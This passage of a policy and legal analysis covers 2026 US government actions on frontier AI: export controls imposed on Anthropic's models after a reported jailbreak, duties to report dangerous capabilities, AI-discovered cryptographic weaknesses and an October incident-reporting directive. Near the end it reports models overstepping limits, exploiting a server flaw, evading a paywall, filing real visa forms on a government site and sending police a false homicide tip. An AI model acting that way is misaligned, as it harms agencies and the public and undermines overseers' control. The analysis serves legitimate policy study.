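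At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What they had found is less clear. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that all six companies had discovered the workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

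A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

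The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Before this order, it had never used one to restrict an AI model.

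### What the two sides say happened

The administration and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that led to the letter. Much of what is known comes from unnamed officials and people close to the company, who spoke to Axios and Fox Business. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also publicly gave the administration's version. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside the company's.

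| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Officials made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI | The government had several notices of the launch and did not object |
| The bypass | It unlocked dangerous abilities; Sacks wrote of the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
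| Talks on 12 June | Officials spent hours early that day trying to get Fable 5 withdrawn | The first call gave a deadline but no details of the threat |
| The company's response | It dismissed the problem and refused to fix it or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything, and its executives replied within 15 minutes |

Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious this bypass was. It later tested several less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but others shared her view, and about 100 security professionals eventually signed an open letter asking the government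 to lift the controls (Fortune, 2026).

The administration had better grounds for concern about what the bypass might lead to. Anthropic says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that Mythos 5 is better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who heard on a Thursday that testers had got past Fable 5's safeguards could not have known by Friday whether a worse method would follow. That was a good reason to test the model urgently, but it does not explain why the company had only 90 minutes to respond.

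Officials have also described the reason for the order differently. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such evaluations. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested the safeguards in place at the time and agree that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since CAISI might have thought the safeguards strong while other officials thought the remaining risk too high. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gave another reason, a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

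The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, contained no technical evidence. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask for the test reports behind the decision and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had held those models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had found something worse than the bypass in Amazon's report.

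### Whether Commerce had the power

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a BIS regulation, lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

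Critics of the order point first to how many people it covered. The regulation concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of American allies.

A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

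Commerce could reply that a model's answers can themselves be technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be an export even though the model never moved. Rozenshtein thinks this argument is plausible, but Harvard Law Review points out that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. Commerce could also argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to enormous numbers of questions. But under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

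The order's legal basis was probably strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. The order also went through less review than a licence application would. The 2018 Act describes an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies, and the four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed it. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and did not need one.

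Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The Washington Examiner reported that more than 100 American institutions regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted the letter as lifting the licence requirement for foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline.

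Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, the fix removed little danger and made the model less useful to people who repair software.

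The new classifier may not have been what persuaded the government. A third letter, dated 30 June, also recorded three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists:

1. The company will proactively detect and address security risks.
2. It will work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models.
3. It will inform the government of malicious activity.

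Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

### Is the promise a legal duty?

No statute or regulation requires Anthropic to make these reports, and the letter does not set a fine for missing one. The company would face penalties only if Commerce restored the licence requirement and Anthropic then broke it. Commerce also reserved the right to restore the requirement whenever circumstances change, so it would not have to prove that Anthropic had failed to report anything. The letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

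Even so, Anthropic has a strong reason to comply. The first order kept its best public model offline for 18 days while the company was preparing for an IPO. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is trivial by comparison. One person familiar with the events told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

The promise is also vaguer than a statute would be. Spencer Fane notes that the terms remain undisclosed, so outsiders do not know what counts as malicious activity, how quickly Anthropic must report it or to which agency. Anthropic's own announcement is a little more specific. In it, the company promises to quickly investigate and notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them.

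A dangerous capability that nobody has misused does not fit any of these descriptions. If the contractor's client were Anthropic, the discovery would be neither malicious activity nor a jailbreak. The promise to address security risks might require the company to do something about the danger, but it would not require the company to tell anyone.

The government might still discover the biological capability through its own testing, because Anthropic has promised officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. However, Anthropic decides which models qualify, and it has not publicly promised to hand over its own test results.

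The commitments bind only Anthropic, not its employees or contractors personally or any other developer. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But other companies could see what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order. A company that gives officials information because it fears such a letter has no legal duty to do so, but it is not acting entirely voluntarily.

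### What other finders can learn from Amazon

Amazon told the developer first, as coordinated disclosure recommends. It then told the government, though it had no legal duty to do so. No use restriction limited what officials could do with the report, so Amazon could not control what followed, and officials restricted the models about a day later. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched", while others regretted that they had never got to use Fable 5. Amazon had also put at risk its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

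Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed severity scale for jailbreaks. In *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a commentary on the settlement, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who organised the open letter, read Anthropic's announcement as quietly blaming Amazon for failing to convey severity properly. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it.

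Finders can answer most of those questions without waiting for an official score. The first question matters most, because the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether weaker models could do the same thing. A finder who ran the same prompts on two or three older models would help officials judge much better how urgently to act. The contractor has already made one such comparison, with a search engine.

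The episode may make developers more wary of outside testers. If a single report can get a product taken off the market in a day, developers have a reason to limit testers' access and require stricter confidentiality agreements. They may also worry about reports from rivals. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down a model every time a vulnerability surfaces, "regardless of who makes the claim". But the episode also gives developers a strong reason to take testers' warnings seriously, which makes private reports more effective.

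Most finders cannot raise a problem with the Treasury Secretary the way Amazon did. A contractor who phoned a government switchboard might get no response. A better system would send reports to a technical body like CAISI, which would test the claim and hear from the developer before anyone restricted the model. Officials could still act at once if a delay would be dangerous, but they would have to give their reasons.

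### The contractor and the foreign colleague

Export rules do not require the contractor to report the biological capability, but they could make it a crime to discuss the discovery with certain people.

Suppose the contractor is unsure how serious the result is and wants to ask a colleague, a French virologist working in the United States on a temporary visa. Telling the virologist that the model gives untrained people real help with a biological weapon should be safe under the export rules, because that statement doesn't explain how to make one. Showing the virologist the transcripts is riskier. If they contain unpublished information needed to produce a listed pathogen, the contractor may be exporting controlled technology to France.

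The published information exclusion would protect some of the transcripts but perhaps not all. A model might only collect steps from open scientific papers and explain them clearly, or it might solve a practical problem that no paper addresses. The contractor found that the model helps more than a search engine, which is consistent with either. Working out which parts are already public would take the same expertise that the contractor wanted from the virologist.

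The confidentiality agreement makes the contractor's position worse because the exclusion for research that scientists intend to publish does not apply to someone who has agreed not to publish. Posting the transcripts online might take them outside the Commerce rules, but it would break the agreement and could help someone build a weapon.

The same problem can arise inside the developer. The agreement lets the contractor speak freely to the company's staff, but the export rules make no exception for colleagues. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and one of them may be the best person to judge the result or fix the model. Rozenshtein thought the June order might cut off some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair its safeguards. If Commerce sent a similar letter about the model being tested, a contractor who was a foreign national could lose access before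 finishing the test.

Emailing the transcripts to the UK AI Security Institute would be an actual export because they would leave the United States. The contractor could send the institute a summary without the technical details, or ask BIS whether the full transcripts need a licence. Showing the transcripts to US officials in the United States would not normally be an export, so the confidentiality agreement is the only obstacle to that report.

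Prosecutors are unlikely to charge someone for asking a colleague's advice in good faith, and a conviction would require proof of a wilful violation. But civil penalties do not require such proof. An export charge can also come out of an investigation into something else, as Thomas Butler's conviction over his plague shipment to Tanzania shows.

Until the contractor knows whether the transcripts contain controlled technology, the safest course is to give them only to US citizens or permanent residents on the developer's staff, and to ask the company's export lawyers before anyone else sees them. A law requiring reports of dangerous capabilities should authorise finders to share the technical details a report needs with the developer's safety staff and the official recipient, whatever their nationality. Otherwise a contractor could have to break either the reporting law or the export rules.

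## Nuclear inventions, secret patents and the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

Unlike the export rules, section 151(c) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires anyone who invents or discovers something useful for producing or using nuclear material to describe it to the federal government, even if it has caused no harm. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made discoveries in cryptography that alarmed American officials, and reported them although no such law covers cryptography.

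### The duty to report a nuclear invention

Section 151(c) (42 U.S.C. 2181(c)) applies to any invention or discovery that helps to produce or use atomic energy or "special nuclear material" (plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium). The duty therefore covers civilian reactors as well as weapons, and it binds private inventors who have never taken government money. The text on FindLaw requires the inventor to file "a report containing a complete description" of the invention. PolicyRisk's *Inventions Relating to Atomic Weapons, and Filing of Reports* gives the deadline as 180 days. The period starts when the inventor first discovers, or first has reason to believe, that the invention is useful for one of these purposes, so waiting for proof does not extend the deadline.

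An inventor who describes the invention in a US patent application within the same 180 days does not have to send a separate report. The government still learns of the invention because the Patent Office must forward applications that appear to concern atomic energy to the Department of Energy, which has taken over this part of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. Under section 152 of the Act, the applicant must also explain how the invention came about, and the government owns anything invented under a contract with the Commission.

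The patent option gives most inventors a selfish reason to tell the government. It does not help someone who designs a better bomb, because the Act bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports*, 2010). Inventors who cannot get a patent or other payment may apply to the government for a cash award if they have complied with section 151(c).

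Section 151(c) sets no penalty, but the Act's general penalty clause covers wilful violations of provisions that have none, with up to two years in prison. An inventor who deliberately failed to report could therefore in principle be prosecuted. Prosecution would be difficult because officials would have to learn of an invention the inventor had kept secret and then show that the silence was wilful, when few people outside the nuclear industry are likely to have heard of the duty.

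### Information that is secret from the start

The Act also creates a category called restricted data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify the information first, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The government holds that this applies even to information a private person works out from public sources.

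Ordinary classification is narrower. The executive order that has governed it since 2009 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they cannot simply classify an AI company's own discovery in biology or cryptography.

Someone who invents a better nuclear bomb must report it to the government under section 151(c), but the rules on restricted data prevent them from telling almost anyone else.

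In 1979 the government tried to use the born-secret rule to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from printing an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified documents and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. He reasoned that wrongly barring the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

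The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the government may treat a private person's own deductions as secret, so the case supports secrecy less than its fame suggests.

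### Secret patents and the orders of 1978

Outside the nuclear field, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to impose secrecy on private inventions. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks up to two years in prison. An inventor who loses money because of an order can claim compensation.

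Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals from earlier years. An order can only follow a patent application, so the Act imposes no duty to report. An inventor who keeps a discovery as a trade secret, or publishes it without seeking a patent, is not subject to an order.

In 1978 the Patent Office, at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued secrecy orders against two cryptographic inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a cheap voice scrambler by a Seattle group led by Carl Nicolai. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

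The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that academics would accept. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a university association, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The scheme let the NSA see some research early but not stop its publication. Officials seem to have wanted something similar from AI companies in 2026, along with a pause in the work itself.

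### HAWK

Anthropic published its first major cryptographic finding of 2026 openly, as is customary in academia. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. The US standards agency NIST was considering it among several schemes meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

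The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. It exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain the security their designers had claimed.

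Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the full attack with working code on 28 July. It could be this open because HAWK was only a candidate and nobody was relying on it.

In the same post, Anthropic described an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it worked. If a law had required a report within a few days of the discovery, Anthropic would have had to report the attack before it could confirm that it worked. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use, and suggested that academia, government and industry work out an answer together.

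### What the companies found, and whom they told

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed and programmers cannot patch them. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and say they did so promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check this.

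*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios column based on private conversations, says the talks with the government began in the summer. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

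If VandeHei is right, the companies reported a dangerous capability as well as particular flaws. A flaw in a cipher is a mathematical fact that matters whoever discovers it. The claim that a model might soon break widely used encryption is a forecast about what the model can do, which makes it much closer to the contractor's finding.

The administration asked the companies to pause the research, according to VandeHei, who could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two unnamed people said all three companies had paused, Google in November. One of the two said Anthropic paused in October. The joint statement describes restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards to stop the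 companies' models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, but it does not mention a pause.

The public heard about the problem on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) connected the advice to private disclosures by AI companies. In its announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA acknowledged those disclosures without naming the companies and warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Data sent this year may therefore be at risk even if nobody can break the encryption until 2030, which is a good reason to warn people early.

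Some outsiders knew more than the announcement revealed. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had received a briefing. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods behind most secure web traffic, could be at risk. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

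Everyone else had to guess what was behind the warning. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked it to papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. A reader could easily have concluded that the NSA was hurrying everyone towards algorithms that Anthropic had just weakened. Three days later the joint statement explained that the reported weaknesses were unrelated to those papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The government could have included that explanation in its first announcement without helping an attacker much.

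| | HAWK attack | Weaknesses disclosed in December |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | A candidate standard that nobody used | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Who heard before the public | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | The US government, British officials and at least one other company |
| What the finders published | The full method and working code | Neither the methods nor the exact dates |
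| Remedy | Choose another scheme or use longer keys | Move to post-quantum standards, which takes years |

### Did any law require the reports?

Apparently no law required the companies to report the cryptographic weaknesses. Section 151(c) covers only nuclear inventions, and the Invention Secrecy Act would have mattered only if a company had tried to patent its method. California's SB 53, the only state AI incident law in force, requires an urgent report only after a critical safety incident, and discovering a weakness in a laboratory is not one. The companies' regular summaries to the state might have mentioned the models' code-breaking ability if an assessment of internal use had covered it, but those summaries go to a Californian emergency agency, not the NSA. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw once somebody is exploiting it, and the companies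 described no attack.

Anthropic's June promises to the government did not clearly require a report either, and they did not bind OpenAI. The early access Anthropic promised might, however, have helped officials discover the same ability. The private talks began before the federal directive of October 2026, so the directive cannot explain why they started.

Both companies had other reasons to do so. They use the vulnerable cryptography themselves and plan to finish replacing it in the first half of 2027. They would also have faced severe criticism if an attacker had used a weakness they knew about. After Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline in June, any developer could see the risk of surprising the government.

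The reports therefore weaken the claim that companies will share dangerous discoveries only if the law requires it. But this case was unusually favourable to reporting, because the discovery threatened the companies' own systems, the defence was already available, and reporting did not require them to admit wrongdoing. A company whose model could help a beginner make a biological weapon would be reporting a problem with its own product, and might have to delay the release.

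VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how officials handled the encryption findings. He does not name the models in the column or explain what legal power the administration used. If the account is accurate, officials are already acting on private reports about capabilities, with no published rule on what companies must report or how they can contest a decision.

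### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the discovery of cryptographic weaknesses. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which ciphers are safe. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She accepts that finders should be careful about disclosing a weakness in systems people use, particularly when defenders need time. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest, but her argument does not depend on it.

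The events of 2026 partly support her. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, though they have not revealed whether they found the same ones. A Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If both figures are right, the pause used up most of the lead it was supposed to protect. The joint statement repeats Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, which is odd if both companies had by then stopped the research at the government's request.

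The case for secrecy depends on how long the repair takes. Replacing the cryptography in banks, power stations and old equipment takes years. The federal government's own deadline is still 2030, even after an executive order moved it up from 2035. Publishing a working attack now would give criminals and spies a long time to use it. Continuing the research without publishing also carries some risk, because someone could steal the results from a company's servers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted that the government should decide who sees such work and when.

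Keeping the method secret seems well justified, at least until the most important systems have migrated. The pause is harder to defend, because a few months' delay is short compared with a migration that will last until 2030. While the best American researchers are idle, defenders cannot learn how serious the weaknesses are or whether the replacements have their own. The pause would make more sense if the companies' security were so poor that theft was likely. Officials may have evidence of that, but they have not published any.

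The NSA is also an awkward agency to report to, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Reuters reported that the agency is considering a right to see any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking first. It could then use a weakness for spying before telling anyone, as Chinese intelligence appears to have done with software flaws. The December warning counts against that suspicion, since it urged everyone to abandon the weak systems, and VandeHei reports that it came sooner than the companies expected. But nobody outside the government can tell what the agency did with the findings before then.

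### When the government may forbid publication

A government order that bans someone from publishing is a prior restraint. American courts treat it as more serious than punishment after publication, because the public never gets to judge what was suppressed. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, summarise the resulting test as requiring the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to apply this test to any law that classified AI research, and they see the Atomic Energy Act as the best precedent for such a law.

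The government would have difficulty meeting this test in the cryptography case, because on 2 December its own agencies announced that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials could reply that this statement assumed the methods would stay secret, and that publishing them would increase the threat. A judge might well accept that argument for a ban on publishing a complete working attack on banking encryption. A ban on revealing that a weakness exists, or on discussing which systems need replacing, would be much harder to justify.

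Cryptographers fought this dispute in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court agreed that the program's source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit sided with him in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Mark and Scher therefore treat *Bernstein* as persuasive rather than binding.

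A request is different from an order, since companies may agree to stay silent. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that informal threats by officials can amount to unconstitutional censorship, and in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. Anthropic could argue that complying with a request from the administration that had shut down its models in June was not really voluntary. But a company that needs the government's goodwill probably does not want to challenge it in court. Anthropic's researchers may want to publish, but they have usually signed away control of their work.

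According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering requiring people in the AI industry to have a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. It is unclear whether the agency intends a formal requirement or who would enforce it. Clearances would make it easier for the government to restrict disclosure, because people who receive them sign secrecy agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who published a book without the agency's review. Clearances would also exclude many foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own discoveries, which would go further than the deemed export rules.

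A bare duty to report would be easier to defend than any of these measures, because the finder could still publish. A first-look rule falls in between, because if the author has to wait while the NSA decides, the wait is itself a restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period and a court to rule promptly. A first-look law with the same safeguards might survive.

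### Section 151(c) and the contractor

The contractor's finding concerns biology, so section 151(c) does not apply. It might not apply even if the model had helped with a nuclear weapon. The section covers inventions and discoveries, and walking a beginner through known methods is neither, though it may be the most valuable help a model can give malicious users.

Suppose instead that the model proposed a new way to enrich uranium. US patent law recognises only human inventors, so the contractor could argue that no "person" had made the invention. The government could reply that the section also covers discoveries, and that the contractor made one by recognising the value of the model's proposal. If that argument succeeded, the contractor would have 180 days to send the government a complete description. On the government's view of restricted data, the transcript might also be secret as soon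 as the model wrote it, so the contractor could be breaking the law by showing it to the developer's safety staff.

A version of section 151(c) for AI would need a much narrower trigger than "useful", since almost any capable model is useful to biologists, including those who work with dangerous pathogens. The law could require a report from anyone with reason to believe that a model gives substantial help towards a weapon, beyond what existing tools provide. Unlike most product-safety laws, this would cover the contractor personally, and the contractor's comparison with a search engine would probably be enough to start the reporting period.

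The 180 days would allow time for an uplift trial, but it is too long for a first notice. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model met its threshold for critical hacking ability, so a report that followed the nuclear timetable could arrive months after the public had the model. Requiring a complete description would also be a mistake. The government wants to know how a nuclear invention works, but a report on a biological capability can leave out the working instructions.

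The patent option is worth adapting. A tester could be excused from reporting if the developer had already reported the finding to the government and given the tester written proof. Most testers would then never need to contact the government, officials would receive fewer duplicate reports, and a developer that wanted to control the disclosure would have a reason to report first.

The Atomic Energy Act's award is also worth copying. A contractor who reports a client may lose the client's future work, and a government payment would cover some of that loss. The payment would need limits, because testers paid for every report would have a reason to exaggerate. The Act lets officials refuse to pay for a useless invention, and an AI law could likewise pay only after government testers had confirmed the result.

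## The United States federal directive of October 2026 and the bills in Congress

No statute required Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found. In October 2026, a White House task force told AI companies that they must report incidents involving their models. The legal basis for this demand is unclear, and a dangerous capability may not count as an incident. A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, with fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to do so.

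### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government briefly imposed a similar duty on companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to report how they protected the models' weights and how the models performed in red-team tests, including tests of whether they could help with biological weapons. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry to assess the country's defence needs. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the Act to compel developers to hand over safety test results.

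That September, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports routine. A company training such a model, or planning to within six months, would have had to notify Commerce every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The questions would have covered red-team results, so the contractor's client would probably have had to disclose the finding, though perhaps months later. Critics thought Biden was stretching a military supply law to supervise software. Defenders could point out that Commerce had long used the same power to run compulsory industry surveys. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

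### Voluntary testing and the September accord

Trump's own measures have mostly been voluntary. Under his order of June 2026, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body examine models that developers choose to submit before release. In late September, six companies signed a four-point plan called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes the plan as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls. Amazon, whose report led to the June order against Anthropic's models, is not on the list.

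The signers are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor might well find the contractor's result. But audits and board reviews inform the company, and officials would learn of the result only if the company or the auditor told them.

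At the same time, the administration officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot reported in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Federal documents have since used "SI", and the Commerce Department's testing body, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI.

### The visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes things its model Claude had done without permission during tests and internal use. These included exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data that required payment, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the agencies publicly.

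One case involved visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All 20 were incomplete, and the department had processed none.

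In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. They complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew, so a reporting deadline that started at discovery would have made little difference. To shorten that part of the delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models.

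Neither case did anyone much harm, but the visa applications were awkward for an administration that had relied on companies to supervise themselves. They led to the first action by the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced on 4 October.

### What the task force demanded

The task force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm quickly. It also told them to cooperate with law enforcement, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), which called the requirement "not optional". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the task force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026)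 called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

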